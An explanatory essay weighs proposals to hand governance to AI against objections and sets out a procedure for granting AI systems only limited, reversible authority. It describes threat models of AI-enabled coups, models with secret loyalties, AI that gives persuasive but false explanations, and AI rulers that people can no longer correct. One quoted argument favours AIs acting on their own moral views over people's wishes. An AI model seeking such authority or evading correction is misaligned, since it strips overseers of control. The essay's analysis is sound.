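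In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over handover, the idea of turning governance over to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described an engineer at a big AI company who thought that rule by a benevolent AI was not ideal but was now the only option left, and still much better than extinction. Two weeks later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that turning governance over to AI was "a terrible idea". *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's own writing suggests otherwise, and repeats Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Any such estimate depends heavily on how people understand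 the word.

Amodei separates AI that governs people from AI that completes tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he favoured turning decisions over to AI where lives or safety were at stake. That is consistent with the distinction if he was talking about tasks. The distinction is harder to maintain inside a government, because governments exercise much of their power through routine tasks. Software that decides which disabled drivers are exempt from the car charge both completes a task and governs people.

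### The argument for handover

The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover with an argument that rests on three premises:

1. The state exists to serve people's own ends.
2. People may automate a service if machines perform it better.
3. AI systems that were aligned, meaning that they shared the aims of the people they served, would govern better than people do.

If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, few residents would insist on human collectors. Alexander sees legislators as providing services too, such as public order and redistribution, and asks why their jobs should be an exception. He rejects successionism, which is critics' name for the view that AIs should replace humans even at humans' expense.

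Alexander's most modest proposal is to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. Officials who want to be tyrants need workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to enforce their orders, and both can refuse. An army of machines without that loyalty would obey whoever controlled it. A president with sole control could stage a coup at any time, and if the law required three officials to agree, the three could stage one together. Alexander accepts that relying on soldiers loyal to democracy would already be a form of handing power to AI, since elected governments would last only as long as the machines supported them.

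Human armies have tried this role. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and in 1960 and 1980 it overthrew elected governments in the republic's name. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would also have to interpret what that loyalty requires. If a president postponed an election because of a war, they would have to decide whether the delay was lawful or the start of a dictatorship.

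A bolder proposal would let an AI model run for president against human candidates. Voters might choose it because it was more honest, more capable and closer to their own opinions. Alexander also discusses a parliament of AI representatives. Each would vote the way the person it represents would vote if that person were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. People could override their representatives on any issue, so they would keep final authority. Voters who elected an AI president would keep it only if they could remove the AI at the next election, which would depend on whom the soldiers obeyed.

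Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further. The pseudonymous blogger, a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Speed matters because very rapid technological progress might require decisions faster than any person could make them. The essay sets six conditions for handover:

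| Condition | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and sometimes views that people don't hold |
| No lock-in | Values that change in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority before AIs take most decisions |
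| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period of joint decisions |

By these standards handover is not yet due, and the blogger says that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president.

Unlike Alexander's argument, this one doesn't depend on the premise that the state serves people's own ends. The blogger wants AIs to reflect on what is right and act on the answer, even if it diverges from what people currently want. The blogger guesses that a world under human control would have less than 10% of the value of one run by a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of a world run according to the correct theory. Together, these guesses leave human control with less than 1% of the possible value. If that were right, almost any risk would be worth taking. But nobody can measure either figure,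 and someone who thinks that people's own choices are part of what makes a future good would not start from these guesses.

### Whether government is only a service

Ruxandra Teslo thinks people should want more from a government than safety and comfort. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she argues that people under a benevolent AI could be well looked after and still have little influence over important public choices. Later generations would inherit this arrangement without having agreed to it. An adult whose parents had chosen her job, home and husband would have a similar complaint, even if they had chosen well.

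Residents hold political power together. A council that ignores 60,000 of 100,000 residents will lose the next election, although no single one of them can remove it. Handover would take that power from all of them at once. A supporter of handover can reply that each person would lose almost nothing, because one vote among 100,000 hardly ever changes a result. But adding up each voter's tiny influence understates the loss, because it leaves out the power they hold as a group.

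Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to Alexander's suggestion that people could simply tell a godlike, benevolent AI, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." The suggestion gives him the same feeling as watching a friend set a world record by prompting Claude to optimise a software-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run. The record is real, but it is hard to say what the friend achieved. If a city got an excellent transport policy from an AI in the same way, it would be just as hard to say what the city had achieved.

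Bentham's Bulldog answers that, on several plausible views, a system of government should be judged by its decisions, not by whether people took part in them. The blogger also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of nearby resources while AIs decide what happens in distant parts of space. That would protect self-government where people live, but it would be worth little if the AIs later became strong enough to ignore the deal.

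Teslo's objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Most residents don't want to decide how long a traffic light stays green, and they lose nothing they value if software does it. But whether to allow cars in the city centre depends on how residents want to live, and many of them would mind having no part in the decision even if they liked the outcome.

### Why skill doesn't confer authority

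The comparison with rubbish collection leaves out the important fact that refuse collectors don't give anyone orders. A robot that empties bins more safely than a person is better at the job, but one that decides what residents may throw away and fines those who disobey also needs the right to do so.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge. His reply to the expert, in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient can refuse a doctor's correct advice to stop smoking, but a resident can't refuse to pay the car charge. Estlund argues that anyone who forces rules on others needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people disagree about who would rule most wisely, so a claim to superior wisdom can't provide that justification,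 even if it's true.

This objection applies only partly to Alexander's AI president, because its authority would come from winning an election and not just from being wise. Bentham's Bulldog describes representative democracy as a kind of handoff. But voters hand power to a representative for a few years, and they can't give away future voters' right to take it back. In 1852 about 97% of French voters approved making Louis-Napoléon their hereditary emperor. Even if that vote had been completely free, it is hard to see how it could have bound their grandchildren.

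Amodei objects that people have always defended autocracy by promising faster and better decisions. In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says he doubts that autocracies deliver such decisions, but would put legitimacy and self-determination ahead of efficiency and security even if they did. He thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. A supporter of government by AI could answer his doubt about results by saying that autocrats fail because they are selfish and badly informed, while an aligned AI would be neither. That reply would not address his point about legitimacy.

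In a 2016 paper on the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithm, the philosopher of law and technology John Danaher argues that public decisions need more than good outcomes, because the people they affect should be able to understand the process and take part in it. Algorithms can prevent this by collecting data in secret or by reasoning in ways that people can't follow. Disclosure laws can address the secrecy but don't help much with the reasoning, because a resident fined by a model couldn't work out why from the billions of numbers inside it.

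Human government is hard to follow too, and few residents could explain their council's budget. An AI official could at least answer every question a resident asked, at any hour and in any language. But residents would also need to know that its explanation described how it actually made the decision, because a persuasive system can give a reason they will accept even if it isn't the real one.

Keeping a person formally in charge may not solve the problem. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that someone who can't understand a system, test its conclusions or intervene in time may keep the legal responsibility but have little real control, and so serve mostly as somebody to blame.

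Having somebody to blame does matter, though. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using software that scored their applications for risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The resignation didn't repair the families' finances, but it showed later ministers that they could lose office over such a failure. That threat wouldn't deter an AI ruler that didn't care about holding office. Engineers could correct its mistakes by retraining it, but only while somebody outside the system had the power to order that. Some would say that this kind of correction matters more than punishing anyone, and that engineers can retrain a model more easily than voters can reform a minister.

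### Whether people could take the power back

The premise that aligned AI would govern better is a prediction about how it would behave once it had power. Teslo replies that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the system still served them. An elected government behaves well partly because of what other people could do to it if it behaved badly, and AI may remove some of those threats.

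Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to follow orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were reluctant to use force. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. Machines that obeyed the president might have cleared the building. Similarly, a general strike can't threaten a government that gets its revenue from automated companies.

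*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could exploit this. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could give models secret loyalties that would persist after governments and armies adopted the models. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The report recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, models that refuse to help with coups, and wider access to powerful systems, so that no single group has a decisive advantage.

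Supporters and opponents of handover can both use this analysis. Alexander concludes that people are too dangerous to be trusted with AI armies, so the armies should answer to principles. An opponent can point out that somebody has to train AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy, that a secret loyalty would be most valuable in those soldiers, and that it would be too late to correct after handover.

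Others argue that aligned superintelligence would end liberal democracy even if nobody intended it to. Elections and courts restrain the powerful because no person or group can defeat everyone else. If one organisation controlled a superintelligence that could outfight any army, a court could rule against it but couldn't enforce the ruling. Rights would survive only if the organisation, or the AI itself, chose to respect them. On this view, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

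The argument depends on a single system getting far ahead of all the others. If many groups had comparable systems, each could resist the rest, although distributing such systems widely would also make them easier to misuse. Critics add that nuclear weapons didn't let the scientists who built them, or the generals who controlled them, take over. But a general who wanted to rule would still have needed thousands of people to cooperate in running ministries and identifying dissidents, work that a superintelligence might do without them.

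AI could also strengthen the institutions that restrain governments. *liberty by design up to speed version* proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI so that they can oversee a government that uses AI, with people remaining in charge. For example, if a transport department could draft 500 regulations a week, a committee of councillors could not read them all, but the committee's AI could pick out the 20 that gave officials new powers. This would help only if the department still obeyed the law and did not ignore the committee.

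People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture giving his own views rather than the company's, Dean Ball describes a business that can do almost everything without human labour. If people only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the machines run it, and competition pushes other businesses to do the same. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and support, and may stop doing so as that dependence disappears. Economic power could then bring political power, making it harder for people to change direction by voting.

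Simply refusing to hand over political authority to AI is less safe than it sounds. *Being Against Handoverism*, from December 2026, finds no alternative to handover that is both stable and better, apart from not building superintelligent AI. One plan it considers, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is to use AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in control and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. The plan would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

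The passage of time strengthens the case for handover in another way. Imagine that leaving people in charge of AI armies carried a 1% chance each year that somebody would seize power permanently. The chance of getting through a century without this happening would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A single handover with a 10% chance of going permanently wrong would be the safer choice within eleven years. But the city, or the world, doesn't have to choose now. If five more years of testing cut the risk of a bad handover from 10% to 3%, the total risk of waiting and then handing over would be

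1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.97) ≈ 7.8%

which is lower than the 10% risk of handing over immediately. These figures are invented, and a higher annual risk would reverse the result. They show what the two sides would have to estimate, which is how fast the danger of waiting accumulates and how much testing could reduce the danger of acting.

A handover could also go wrong even if the system does exactly what people intended, because their values may be mistaken. If a benevolent system had taken charge in 1800 and faithfully preserved the values of the time, most women might never have got the vote. For this reason, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that revise their values. However, an AI that can do this may abandon the values that made people trust it. Temporary authority avoids the worst of both problems, because people can change their minds and then change the system. If the authority is permanent, correcting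 mistakes depends entirely on the system's own reasoning.

### What governments and organisations have tried

No government is known to have given an AI system final authority, though several have given AI systems titles that overstate their role. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister for public procurement. He said it would make tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained legally answerable. That December, a court put the director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations of tender rigging. Whatever the outcome of the case, software can't make tenders free of corruption if the people who run it choose the criteria and the data.

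The United Arab Emirates has given AI a less theatrical and possibly more important role in drafting laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update laws, and said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later the government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Rulers and ministers still approve the laws, but no elected parliament can reject them, so few people outside the government can contest what the system drafts.

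A democratic vote doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT wrote the text. The councillors had full authority over the law, but it isn't clear that they did much more than approve it. That may not matter for a short law about water meters.

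Voters have shown little interest in AI candidates. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to vote in Parliament according to residents' views gathered by a chatbot. He got 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to follow the decisions of a chatbot called VIC, and received about 3% of the vote. In both cases a human would have held the office. These results, like those of the "AI mayor" in Tama City, are weak evidence of how voters would treat a more capable system.

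Shareholder voting offers more useful evidence, because it involves real decisions with a definite result. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for its votes at American companies. Instead, it would rely on an internal AI platform to analyse company meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers. The managers can disagree with the platform. Their investors could learn a lot if the firm published how often the managers disagreed and whether they were right.

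Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are online groups whose members vote with digital tokens, often on how to spend a shared fund. Turnout is usually low, and in 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports a network that such groups use, said it was developing AI delegates that could vote for absent members. Trials of AI delegates in DAOs can be riskier than they look, because in many DAOs software carries out the result of a vote automatically. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens to control a vote at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and passed a proposal that sent its funds to himself. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, though no AI was involved. The loan, the vote and the payment all happened in one transaction, and a delay of a few days between the vote and the payment would have given people a chance to stop it.

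### A procedure for granting authority

The city needs a way to decide what each AI system may do, and the system's official title won't help. It could use three levels of authority:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a decision, which a person then makes |
| Act after a delay | Make a decision that takes effect on a fixed date unless a person stops it |
| Act within limits | Make a decision that takes effect at once and that people can reverse |

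There is no level for final authority. To choose between these three, officials would answer four questions about each kind of decision.

**Reversibility:** How quickly could the city undo a bad decision, and what harm would remain?

**Stakes:** What could the worst plausible decision cost the person it hurt most? An average would hide a disaster for one household.

**Contestability:** Can the people affected find out what the system decided and why, and get a hearing from a person who can change it?

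**Override:** Could a named official stop the system today and run the service without it?

Officials should set a system's level of authority by the criterion it meets least well. A system that explains its decisions clearly shouldn't get more authority if nobody can switch it off, and an off switch does little for someone who has already lost her home because of a decision. Officials should also require a track record at one level before they allow the next. For example, a system could spend a year recommending decisions while people make them and record what happens.

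Accuracy matters too, but less than it might seem. The expected harm from a decision is roughly

p × (h × t + k)

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, h is the harm per day while it stands, t is the number of days before someone corrects it, and k is the harm that nobody can undo. Take a permit that costs a resident £50 for each day she wrongly goes without it, and assume no lasting harm. A human official makes a mistake in 10% of cases, and the resident gets it corrected in 10 days. An AI system makes a mistake in only 5%, but corrections take 60 days because nobody is sure who can change its decisions. The expected harm is 0.10 × £50 × 10 = £50 per case with the official and 0.05 × £50 × 60 = £150 with the AI. The city would do better to speed up corrections than to buy a more accurate model. If corrections took 10 days under both, the AI's expected harm would fall to £25.

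An override works only if people use it, and few users of the Habermolt platform ever revised an opinion their agent had written. The city can test whether its own officials catch mistakes by occasionally slipping deliberate ones into the decisions they review. If they catch six out of 20, the override works about 30% of the time. Officials should use that figure, not the one in the system's manual, to answer the question about override.

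People also need to remain able to do the work. A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that a successful handoff makes this harder, because human skill starts to look unnecessary when the AIs perform well. Aviation has the same problem, and in 2013 America's regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The city could switch each system off for one unannounced week a year and have its staff take over. If the service collapsed, the city would move the system to a lower level of authority until the staff could manage again.

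Every grant of authority should expire, perhaps after two years, unless elected councillors vote to renew it. Power then returns to people if the council does nothing. Otherwise, a busy or divided council could leave a failing system in place for years. No system should decide anything about its own powers, the officials who oversee it, or the elections and courts that could remove it. A mistake in any of these decisions could destroy the means of reversing it, even though the decision may look reversible.

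Emergencies are the hardest case for this procedure, as Bentham's Bulldog's argument about speed implies. If a river floods, software may need to close a tunnel before any official has read the warning. The council could approve a short list of such actions in advance and let each one last six hours unless a person extends it. This wouldn't cover an emergency that nobody had foreseen. A supporter of handover would say that people will die because of that gap, and in some cases they may be right. The council would accept that risk to avoid giving a system general power to decide when an emergency exists.

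### Three decisions about the car charge

The table applies the four questions to three decisions that the city would face.

| | Price for the next hour | A request for an exemption | Whether to adopt the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Within an hour, with refunds | Within weeks, but a resident may already have lost her job | Within months, though closed shops may not reopen |
| Stakes | A few pounds per driver | High for a few people | High for many people |
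| Contestability | Published formula and a refund form | Written reasons and a hearing with an officer | Public debate, elections and courts |
| Override | Staff return to a fixed price | An officer grants the exemption | Only if the council itself decides |
| Authority | Act within limits | Grant at once, but only advise on refusals | Advise |

Software already sets prices like the one in the first column. On a stretch of Interstate 66 near Washington, D.C., tolls can change every six minutes according to traffic. In their first week, in December 2017, the toll for solo drivers reached $40 for about ten miles. The council should therefore set a range, such as £2 to £8, and limit changes to £1 an hour. It should also decide what the price is for, which is a political decision. A system that aims only to keep traffic moving will charge most when carers and cleaners have to travel, while one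 that also protects low earners will allow slower traffic. The software can calculate the best price for either aim.

If the system wrongly grants an exemption, the city loses a little money, but if it wrongly refuses one, a night-shift nurse may have to give up her job before she wins an appeal. The system should therefore be able to approve requests by itself but should send every likely refusal to an officer. Officers would need 2,500 hours a year to decide 10,000 requests at 15 minutes each. If the system could approve 7,000 of them, officers would need 750 hours for the rest. They would have to watch for applicants whom the system rarely approved, such as people who write poor English, because they would wait longest. Officers should also review a random sample of the approvals, in case applicants learned which phrases win approval.

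Under Teslo's argument, people should decide whether to adopt the charge. AI systems could forecast its effects, search for a better discount scheme and help each resident understand how it would affect her. AI representatives could hold an advisory vote, and the council could publish the result beside a poll of residents who had voted directly. A ten-point difference between the two would be a good reason not to make the AI vote binding. Residents or their elected councillors would then make the decision.

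The council could also make the decision easier to reverse by starting with a trial. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for about seven months from January 2006, and traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. The city then suspended the charge and held a referendum that September, in which a narrow majority of its voters chose to bring it back. A trial would let residents judge the forecasts, and the systems that made them, against what had happened on their own streets, although the car charge still wouldn't be a decision for software to make.
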